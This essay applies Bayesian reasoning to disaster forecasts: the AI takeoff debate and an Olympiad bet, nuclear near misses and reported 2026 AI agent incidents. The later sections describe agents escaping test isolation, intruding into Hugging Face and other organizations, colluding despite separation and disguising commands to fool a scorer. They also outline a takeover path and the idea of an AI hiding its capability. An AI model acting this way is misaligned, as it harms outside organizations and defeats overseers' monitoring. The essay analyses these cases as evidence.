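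In the peso example, a forward price 0.3 cents below the official rate could reflect a 10% chance of losing 3 cents, a 5% chance of losing 6 cents, or a 30% chance of losing 1 cent. If the gap narrows to 0.15 cents next year, the modeller can halve the probability and fit the new price equally well. No price could count against the explanation while the modeller is free to choose both the probability and the size of the loss.

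Chen, Dou and Kogan call a model's reliance on features that the underlying economic data barely reveal "dark matter". They measure it by comparing how precisely one can estimate those features from the economic data alone with how precisely one can estimate them when the model must also match prices. A large difference suggests that the model will be hard to refute and may do badly on new data.

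A modeller can reduce the problem by estimating the disaster's probability from something other than the prices that probability is supposed to explain. For the peso, the estimate could be based on how often governments with similar reserves and inflation had devalued. Forward prices would then test the estimate, because they could be inconsistent with it.

### Two stories about AI takeoff

One dispute about AI was about whether a forecast of a sudden event implied anything testable beforehand. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, debated takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Yudkowsky described his own forecast as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He described Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until the growth itself ends the world.

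Scott Alexander summarized the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's main claim was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require average growth of 19% a year, which everyone would notice.

Christiano's reason was that people who can build a powerful machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would already have been useful. He pointed to the Industrial Revolution, ships and chess programs, which all improved gradually. But he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so he did not rule out Yudkowsky's story.

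Yudkowsky preferred the examples of nuclear bombs and human evolution. No slightly worse atomic bomb destroyed part of a city the year before Hiroshima. Chimpanzee brains are bigger than rhesus monkey brains by about the same ratio as human brains are bigger than chimpanzee brains, yet only the step to humans led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas AI companies look hard for ways to make their products more useful, so they are unlikely to miss a large, easy improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that this should make some difference but did not think it made a gradual path likely.

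Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect little visible change even if AI's abilities grew smoothly. Regulators might not allow self-driving cars on the roads in the few years between their invention and the end of the world. An AI that planned to take over might pretend to be less capable than it was. Both are possible, but each makes the absence of early change weaker evidence against his forecast.

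Christiano's story has a similar weakness, because people can choose what to measure after the event. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Researchers barely notice when it goes from 5 to 15, but everything changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Someone who later plots the right quantity will find steady growth. If a gradual takeoff means only that some smooth graph exists, almost no history could refute the forecast. Christiano's claim about doubling times avoids this problem because he names the quantity in advance.

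### The search for a disagreement

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He thought that if they disagreed so deeply about AI's future, they ought to disagree about something that would happen sooner. Yudkowsky replied that they both predicted the near future by extending trends in straight lines, so their forecasts might agree until shortly before the catastrophe.

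Christiano accepted that this could be true, but said that Yudkowsky could not then claim, five years later, that the world had looked the way he said it would. Yudkowsky complained in turn that Christiano said the language model GPT-3 had not surprised him much, but had made no public forecast of it.

Several small disagreements would have been enough. Christiano suggested a list of startling events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20% chance each and Christiano gave 5%. If none of five such events happened, the odds in favor of Christiano's view would rise by a factor of (0.95/0.8)⁵, or about 2.4, which is about 1.2 bits of evidence. This assumes that the five events are independent, so five questions about the same laboratory's next model would provide less evidence.

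Yudkowsky did name events that he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. According to the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they included the world economy doubling in any four years before the end, and $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model. Christiano did not expect such an expensive training run before the main danger had arrived. He was willing to bet on growth, and offered a 25% chance of four years in a row of growth above 10% before 2045. But the bet was hard to settle, because Yudkowsky could not win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and by then he would have little use for the winnings.

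### The Olympiad bet

The one near-term disagreement that Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to define was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Christiano at first thought that an AI gold medal was well over five years away. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any of them. Yudkowsky had given at least a 16% chance of gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

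| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| No AI gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.1 in favour of Christiano | 0.13 bits |

It would take nearly eight such failures to balance one success, which is fair because both men thought failure far more likely. On his own probabilities, Christiano expected to gain 0.04 bits on average from the bet (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1), and Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.05, so neither could expect to learn much about who was the better forecaster.

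A higher forecast from Yudkowsky would have made a better test, and Christiano invited him to raise his figure before the contests. If Yudkowsky had said 33%, a gold would have been two bits of evidence for his view, and a failure would have been almost half a bit for Christiano's.

The one bit of evidence in this calculation applies to the two stated numbers, and the theories behind them may warrant a smaller update. One commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's by only about 5% after a gold. Christiano mostly agreed that observers need not double that relative weight, since neither man had thought about the question carefully or for more than a few hours.

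Christiano also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Given an 8% chance of gold, conservation of expected evidence implies that four contests without one should have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 24%, and of a hard takeoff to about 28%.

### The results of July 2025

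In 2024 a Google system that included AlphaProof, a program specialized in formal proofs, solved four of the six Olympiad problems and reached the silver standard. Christiano had said beforehand that he would not count a silver for either side. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he explained when he would concede, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the students' time limits. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

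On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold standard on the International Math Olympiad (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The company said the model had worked without tools or internet access and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof for OpenAI. The model solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

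Two days later, Google announced the same score on the same five problems, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The competition's coordinators had graded Google's proofs, so the bet can be settled without trusting OpenAI.

A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market then resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The market's rules required only one man's acknowledgement, so the resolution does not show whether Yudkowsky publicly claimed the win.

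Christiano's other forecast held up. The sixth problem was the hardest in 2025 by the rule he had set in advance, and neither company's model solved it. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that question, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate and the result adds no support for Christiano's view. The question was closer to the bet Christiano had first wanted, because he worried that a machine might collect enough points from routine problems in a lucky year without being able to solve a hard one.

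### Whether anyone learned much

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), a newsletter from a group that tracks AI progress, argues that 2025 was such a year. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved five problems, rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one earlier contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two earlier problems were as hard as the sixth.

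AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Two months before, a Google model had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The contest therefore left a wide gap in which nobody could tell how good the new models were. Epoch AI also found little creativity in their proofs. On the first problem, a human can see in a sentence that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. (AI systems have since gone well beyond this level of mathematics.)

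Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps, even though no program could check proofs written in ordinary language.

This verdict is consistent with a full bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, because the two calculations start at different times. The bet compares forecasts from 2021 and 2022 with events up to July 2025. Epoch AI asks what the July results added for someone who already knew about AlphaProof and the spring's models. Most of the news had arrived before those results. Before the contest, the market stood at 45%, more than five times Christiano's old figure, and Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

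Readers of OpenAI's announcement disagreed in the same way. In the discussion *openai claims imo gold medal*, one said the medal "was obviously going to happen", and another replied that the market had been at around 40%. A forecast made before the contest and quoted there put AlphaProof's chance of gold at 70%, but predicted that it would win by grinding through a lucky set of problems. An AI did win gold, but it was a different kind of system. Asking which method would win, and not only whether an AI would win gold, would have taught a forecaster more.

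### Fast progress or a sudden takeoff

The bet was a better test of how fast AI would improve at mathematics than of whether takeoff would be sudden. AI could improve quickly and still visibly change the economy for years before it surpassed people, or it could improve slowly for decades and then improve suddenly. A commenter in 2025 had lost track of the theories behind the two forecasts, but recalled that people had often treated slow progress and smooth takeoff as one view because Christiano seemed to hold both.

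An example with invented numbers shows the difference between evidence for fast progress and evidence for a sudden takeoff. Suppose an AI gold medal by 2025 had a 20% chance if progress is fast and a 4% chance if it is slow, whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. Suppose also that progress is fast in 60% of the worlds with a sudden takeoff and 40% of those with a gradual one. The chance of gold is then 13.6% in the sudden worlds and 10.4% in the gradual ones. Someone who began with even odds on both questions should become 83% confident in fast progress after a gold medal, but only 57% confident in a sudden takeoff.

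Christiano planned to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, which implies that he thought a gold 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be sudden. He reasoned that a gold would show that AI depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on the slow, predictable growth of models. Yet in the same post he also listed reasons why the bet would be weak evidence about smooth progress. He expected smooth progress mainly in crowded fields where companies invest heavily. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and there was not much of a trend to extend, so his theory allowed for a leap there.

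The results were not especially abrupt. AI reached silver a year before gold, and many models made partial progress in between. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described the gold medal as one more step in a series, from problems that take a skilled person about six seconds to ones that take one minute, then ten, then a hundred. That looks like a straight line on a logarithmic graph. But OpenAI picked those four benchmarks after the fact, so the line is open to Yudkowsky's objection that somebody can always draw one in hindsight.

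### What a claim about takeoff rules out

In another exchange, from around 2023, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected when Christiano treated revenue from language models as evidence about takeoff. Byrnes thought these models were a different kind of technology from the AGI he was worried about, so his theory made no prediction about their revenue. Similarly, conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Physicists use other knowledge to find the half-life, and nobody counts that against the conservation law.

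Byrnes is right that a theory need not predict everything, but Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does imply something about this question. If AI that falls short of AGI transforms the world economy, that is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the change came before AGI. Anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff must therefore expect the revenue of lesser systems to stop growing before they transform the economy. In the physics example, conservation of energy likewise limits the total energy of what comes out when tritium decays.

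Byrnes accepted this much, and suggested that language models might level off after having about as much effect as the internet or the car. Christiano then asked how likely Byrnes thought each possible level was. If revenue could level off anywhere, each level it passes is some evidence against the theory. If Byrnes was sure that it would level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year, revenue below that range would not be evidence against the theory, but Christiano asked what principle would allow $1 trillion and forbid $10 trillion.

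The elapsed share F can be calculated here using revenue instead of time. The table compares two versions of the levelling-off theory with a rival theory in which revenue is certain to pass every amount shown. In both versions, revenue is equally likely to level off during any tenfold increase within the range.

| Yearly revenue passed without AGI | Evidence against a limit between $1 billion and $10 trillion | Evidence against a limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion |
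|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.4 bits | 0 |
| $100 billion | 1 bit | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 2 bits | 0 |
| $3.2 trillion | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Byrnes had a fair defence of the right-hand column, at least for small amounts. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had put up with poor machine translation since the 1990s. Anyone could have foreseen that ordinary AI would earn a billion dollars, so reaching that sum was no test. He thought people should pay attention to Christiano's more surprising prediction that such systems would grow into something worth many trillions. That had not yet happened.

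Christiano thought the growth so far was already evidence that deep learning, the method behind these models, would transform the world. If it was going to, he thought the models' rapid rise in usefulness and revenue was almost certain to happen first. If it wasn't, he gave that rise about a 25% chance, so the likelihood ratio was roughly four. He said he had raised his own probability of transformation from 25% to 50%, a little less than the 57% that a factor of four would justify.

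### Revenue and growth up to 2026

When Byrnes and Christiano had this exchange, language models earned about $1 billion a year. By 2026 the largest AI companies were each taking in tens of billions. If total revenue is near $100 billion, the version of the theory that allows a wide range of limits has lost about one bit of support, and the version with a limit above $1 trillion has lost none. Byrnes's view is much closer to the second version, because he compared AI with the internet, whose effect on the economy he thought exceeded $10 trillion.

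The growth fits Christiano's expectation that companies would invest heavily in AI and earn a great deal from it well before any takeoff. It is harder to tell how far it counts against Yudkowsky. One participant in the exchange with Byrnes recalled that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once stressed a takeoff that would come before weaker AI had changed the world much, and complained that Yudkowsky had never acknowledged moving towards Christiano's view. In the 2021 debate, however, Yudkowsky was already saying that he cared little about how much money AI made before the end and that he, too, extrapolated straight-line trends. He gave no probability for revenue on this scale. The growth would favour Christiano by 0.6 bits if Yudkowsky would have said 60% and Christiano 90%, but would favour neither if both would have said 90%.

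Christiano conceded that a person could consistently expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about present systems, if they expected AGI very soon. Revenue would then have no time to reach the trillions, however quickly it grew. Rapid technical progress since 2021 makes that position easier to hold, even though rising revenue supports Christiano's picture of the years before takeoff.

Christiano's claim about doubling times remains untested. World output still grows at roughly 3% a year, which both stories predict for any year not close to a takeoff. Growth of 3%, 10%, 25% and 42% in four successive years would double the economy and satisfy his condition, even if the economy doubled again in the fifth year. A year of ordinary growth therefore hardly counts against a gradual takeoff, even one that starts the following year.

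## Do near misses and small failures support the forecast?

People learn little from a year of ordinary growth, or from a dry year at the dam. They may learn more from a near miss, when the disaster could have happened but did not. Suppose a gate jams during a storm, and the water comes within a hand's width of the top of the dam before workers free it. One resident says the engineer was right to worry, while another points out that the dam held.

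The two residents are talking about different probabilities. The chance of a disaster in any year is roughly the chance that a dangerous situation occurs, times the chance that it ends in disaster. Because the gate jammed but the dam survived, the town has reason to raise its estimate of the first probability and lower its estimate of the second. Whether its estimate of the yearly chance of disaster rises depends on what it believed beforehand.

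### Close calls with nuclear weapons

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. He counted 66 tails in a row from 1955, which is weak evidence about a small chance of heads. But he argues that people can learn more by watching how the coin falls, because a coin that teeters on its edge before landing on tails is a worse sign than one that drops flat.

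His main example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. According to an account that came out only in 2002, one submarine captain gave orders to arm his nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, a fact that became public only in 1992.

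In 1999, after the war in Kosovo, a British general refused an American general's order for action at Pristina airport because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. He said, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Since one of the two generals was willing to take the risk, Hellman suggests there was roughly a 50% chance that another officer in the British general's place would have obeyed. Two people are a very small sample, and obeying would have led at most to a clash, several steps short of nuclear war.

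Whether a crisis that ends peacefully is evidence of danger depends on which views are being compared. The table gives made-up probabilities for a single year under three views. In the first, a crisis breaks out in 10% of years and one crisis in five leads to war. In the second, a crisis breaks out in only 2% of years and one in a hundred leads to war. In the third, crises are as common as in the first but as unlikely to lead to war as in the second.

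| What happens in the year | Frequent, dangerous crises | Rare, manageable crises | Frequent, manageable crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Crisis without war | 8% | 2% | 9.9% |
| War | 2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

A crisis without war multiplies the odds of the first view against the second by four, which is two bits of evidence for danger. It slightly lowers the odds of the first view against the third, which is 0.3 bits of evidence against danger. A near miss should therefore alarm people who thought such crises hardly ever arose, and slightly reassure those who already knew that they did.

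Engineers study partial failures for the same reason. Before July 2000 no Concorde had ever crashed, so the supersonic airliner looked perfectly safe. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Hellman points out that Concorde tyres had burst and punctured tanks before. The tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a tank. Engineers could have used fires on other aircraft to estimate how likely the remaining steps were.

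Concorde's tyre failures are easier to recognise as a warning now than they were before the crash. Airlines had also found cracks in Concorde wings, lost parts of rudders in flight and listed 152 engine problems, 55 of which they considered significant risks. None of these caused the crash. An analyst in 1999 could have concluded that the plane was more dangerous than its safety record suggested, but would have had trouble identifying the tyres as the likely cause of a crash.

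### Twenty near misses in a row

Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, argues that each near miss makes the next crisis less likely to end badly, not more likely as some people believe. He counts high-risk years instead of single crises and compares two hypotheses, one in which half of such years end in catastrophe and one in which 5% do. Twenty near-miss years in a row have a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, under the first hypothesis and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, under the second. The record therefore favours 5% over 50% by about 375,000 to 1, or 18.5 bits.

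This number is so large because 50% is an extreme hypothesis. The same twenty years favour 5% over 10% by only 3 to 1, and 1% over 5% by 2.3 to 1. They rule out the idea that every crisis has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, but they hardly help to choose among the smaller figures. That choice matters because another twenty high-risk years would have a 64% chance of including a catastrophe at 5% each, but an 18% chance at 1% each. CRASSH's *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, a blog post from a Cambridge research centre, makes both points, saying that cool heads have usually prevailed but have had to do so on a great many occasions.

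Grilo also calculates the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, using a version of Laplace's rule for each of the two factors. If there have been N near-miss years and no catastrophe in T years, and both factors start at 1/2, then:

P(catastrophe next year) = (1 + N)/(2 + T) × 1/(2 + N)

The first factor is the chance that next year is a high-risk year, and the second is the chance that such a year ends in catastrophe. The next table gives the results for an 80-year record.

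| Near-miss years | Next year is high-risk | A high-risk year ends in catastrophe | Catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 26% | 4.5% | 1.2% |

Near misses raise the estimated overall danger here because they show that high-risk years are more common than people had assumed. But most of the increase comes from the first few, and no number of near misses can more than double the figure in the first row. That limit depends on the starting assumption that half of high-risk years end in catastrophe. For somebody who started by assuming 5%, the same twenty near misses would raise the estimated danger for next year more than tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.64%. A long list of near misses should therefore most alarm people who had thought that high-risk years were rare and seldom ended in catastrophe.

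### Occasions that differ, and occasions nobody counted

Grilo's calculation treats all high-risk years as equally dangerous, and they were not. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk of nuclear war since 1955, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. Suppose that crisis had a 40% chance of ending in war and nineteen other occasions had a 1% chance each. The world would then have had a 50% chance of surviving all twenty. Its survival favors a 1% risk for the Cuban crisis over a 40% risk by only 0.7 bits of evidence. So the ratio of 375,000 to 1 gives little reassurance about another crisis of that size, and Hellman thinks the world would have to be extremely lucky to survive more than a few.

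Grilo has a different explanation for a long run of near misses: the incidents never came very close to catastrophe. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an essay on global risks, accepts that people involved in an incident may overestimate the danger, but adds that they may also miss a real one. The men on the American destroyers missed a real danger, and for forty years anyone who used their crisis to estimate the risk missed it too.

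If historians discover a crisis that nobody knew about, N goes up by one, which barely changes the danger for next year in Grilo's formula once N is large. Finding that a known crisis came closer to war than people thought, as with the submarine, is more worrying because it raises the estimated chance that such a crisis ends in war, even though N stays the same.

The number of near misses also depends on the definition. The essay offers several, including incidents in which somebody broke safety rules and only emergency measures prevented disaster, incidents that some participants thought very dangerous, and incidents in which several but not all of the causes of a catastrophe coincided. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which the use of nuclear weapons was even remotely plausible. Each near miss multiplies the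 odds favouring a 5% chance of catastrophe per incident over a 50% chance by 1.9. Five near misses would favour the lower figure by 25 to 1, compared with 375,000 to 1 for twenty.

Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war to be on the order of 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would more likely than not experience one. The bottom row of the table above gives nearly the same figure, but both estimates rest on rough starting assumptions, so their agreement adds little support for either.

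### AI agents that reached real systems

Until 2026, the debate about small failures in AI mostly concerned tests and simulations. On 21 July that year, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that such models were increasingly able to sustain long hacking operations on practice networks. OpenAI took the incident to mean that they could do this on real networks too.

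OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), states that the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. No customer data at OpenAI was affected. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked through the records of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of an outside organization. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the access.

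Unlike in the nuclear cases, we know how many opportunities there were for these incidents to occur. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six were affected, or about one in 23,500. The firm thinks that disclosures by two companies do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. That seems right, and the low rate is only mildly reassuring because developers run hundreds of thousands of such tests.

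Smaller failures also preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent left an unauthorized note for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to have no access. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. The Hugging Face break-in followed on 11 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, 55 days after the first unintended internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

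### What the incidents do to the forecast

These incidents may be evidence about the risk of human extinction, even though none of them was a near miss for it. The next table compares three accounts of AI's future using made-up probabilities. It also shows what would have followed if no such incident had happened by mid-2026.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of such incidents | After the incidents | If there had been none |
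|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster with no earlier signs | 10% | 20% | 4% | 15% |
| Disaster after growing failures | 20% | 80% | 35% | 7% |
| No disaster | 70% | 40% | 61% | 78% |

The incidents raise the total probability of disaster from 30% to 39%, but they cut the probability of a disaster without earlier signs by more than half. The same events that make AI look more dangerous therefore weaken the strict sudden-event forecast, in which conditions stay ordinary until the end. A year without incidents would have lowered the total probability and raised the probability of a disaster without earlier signs, for the same reason that the lack of incidents in 1942 favoured a coordinated attack over scattered sabotage.

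A forecaster can avoid this loss by saying beforehand that small failures will come first and only the final turn will be abrupt. If the first row had a 70% chance of such incidents instead of 20%, its probability would rise from 10% to 14%. Yudkowsky and Soares can partly claim this version, since they list bad behaviour by present systems as something their theory predicts. But they can't use this version when an incident happens and the strict version when nothing does.

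### Comfort and alarm from the same year

*My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Robins, 2026) records how one person's estimate changed over the year of these incidents. P(doom) is a common term for a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity or do it comparable harm. Robins goes through a list of claims, any one of which would avert doom if true, and gives each a probability.

The incidents made Robins less confident in one of these claims and more confident in another. He lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, partly because capable systems had done things they described as wrong. He calls this evidence fairly weak, and his philosophical views had also shifted. But he raised his probability that people would catch and stop a dangerous AI from 20% to 30%, because companies and officials had responded to "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable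 incidents. He had feared that AI would jump from harmless to lethal, leaving no time to react.

For doom to happen by a route that requires both claims to be false, the first change multiplies its probability by 1.21 (from 70% to 85%) and the second by 0.875 (from 80% to 70%). Together they raise it by only 6%. The headline figure rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, but mainly because Robins stopped discounting his own reasoning so heavily. If he had applied his new method to the previous year's reasoning, he would already have arrived at 15.5%. (One of the discounts he dropped relied on humanity's survival so far, which he now dismisses as a selection effect, although Thomas's objections apply to that dismissal.)

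Robins goes too far when he writes that the year has "disproven" the hypothesis of a sudden jump. With the probabilities in the table, the incidents are four times as likely if disaster follows growing failures as if it comes without warning signs (two bits of evidence). That weakens the sudden-jump hypothesis substantially but is far from refuting it, since a jump could still follow a long series of minor break-ins.

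His comfort depends on people responding well, and their record is mixed. OpenAI delayed training runs and tightened its isolation and monitoring after the attack, and its disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But OpenAI had its own smaller warnings in May and did not understand them until after the larger failure.

Ajeya Cotra draws a darker conclusion. She took part in an independent investigation of the attack, run by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months before, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

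Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear. In about 7% of the records her team examined, agents had disguised which commands they ran. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. Some readers questioned how much the incident shows about the agents. One asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection at all, and another suspected that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their task.

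"More than 50% of the way" is a feeling, as Cotra says, and nobody has a scale to measure it. Hellman's method of splitting an accident into steps is more useful. Suppose a takeover requires agents to defy their instructions, escape confinement, stay hidden from anyone who could stop them, and gain so much power that nobody can stop them. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would start with a 6% chance of takeover, and should move to 25% on learning that the first two steps are possible. Someone who was already 95% sure of each of the first two steps, and gave the others 50%, would start at 23% and also end at 25%. Much of the disagreement about how shocking the incident was may come from different expectations about the early steps. The later steps remain untested, and the agents at Hugging Face failed to stay hidden.

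### How one event can push two camps apart

A few months before the attack, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gave a very similar hypothetical example, in which a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws. One camp concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control over them, so the risk has gone up. The other concludes that the scare will lead to regulation in time, so the risk has gone down. The essay calls this "differential screening".

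Both camps can be following Bayes' rule. Suppose each starts with a 30% probability of catastrophe. The alarmed camp thinks a serious incident has an 80% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if not. The hopeful camp reverses these figures because it thinks catastrophes mostly happen without warning.

| | Alarmed camp | Hopeful camp |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident, overall | 52% | 68% |
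| Probability of catastrophe after an incident | 46% | 18% |
| Probability of catastrophe after no incident | 12.5% | 56% |

The bottom row follows from conservation of expected evidence and shows what each camp must accept if it holds its position. It would be worth asking both camps whether they held these views in 2025.

According to the essay, evidence of this kind can keep the camps apart indefinitely. It models the gap between them as a random walk, in which some events widen the gap and others narrow it. If every event moves the gap by s bits and a share q of events widens it, closing a gap of G bits takes G/(s(1 − 2q)) events on average when q is below one half. A ten-bit gap with one-bit steps takes an average of 20 events to close if a quarter of them widen it, and 100 if 45% do. If q is one half or more, the average is infinite. The model is sound, but the essay does not count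 how many real events have widened the gap.

The camps can learn which of them is the better guide without the essay's remedy of agreeing beforehand on what an event would mean. In the table, the hopeful camp gave the incident a 68% chance and the alarmed camp 52%, so the incident is 0.4 bits of evidence for the hopeful camp's model, even though it drives the camps' estimates of catastrophe apart. An onlooker who trusted both camps equally at the start would come to trust the hopeful camp slightly more, but she would put the probability of catastrophe at 30% both before and after the incident.

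### What each camp would have to say before the next incident

Another break-in would no longer favor one camp's forecast over the other's. OpenAI wrote in July that it expects such incidents to become more common, and if both camps now give another break-in a 90% chance within a year, its likelihood ratio will be 1. To test their disagreement, the camps would have to forecast something on which they still differ, such as who will discover the next incident and how much harm it will do before then.

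The hopeful camp's case depends on people noticing problems and responding, so it could put a probability on their doing so. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the developer will catch the next serious incident before the agents reach anyone else's systems, and the alarmed camp gives 30%. If the developer catches it in time, that is 1.4 bits of evidence for the hopeful camp. If not, it is 1.8 bits for the alarmed camp. The two camps would have to agree beforehand on what counts as serious and who decides.

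Cotra wrote at the end of August 2026 that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This forecast is difficult to check because agents may have the capability without using it, and a hidden operation may stay hidden. To make it checkable, she would have to name a test or inspection whose result could count against the forecast.

Undiscovered incidents are a problem for any such wager, since a year with no reported incidents could mean that the safeguards worked or that incidents were concealed. Systematic reviews like Anthropic's, which found three separate incidents in 141,006 runs, would help. If new safeguards have changed nothing, a second review of the same size should find about three more, with only a 5% chance of finding none. If they have cut the rate to a tenth, the chance of finding none is 74%. Finding none would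 therefore favour a tenfold reduction over no change by a factor of 15, or 3.9 bits, provided that the new models were about as capable as the old ones and the reviewers could still trust the records.

The reviewers would also need to consider more than the count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after any such event, including whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. The two camps could put a probability on each answer now. The alarmed camp would also have to say now how much a clean review would reassure it. Otherwise, it could repeat Earl Warren's argument by deciding afterwards that the agents must have hidden the evidence.
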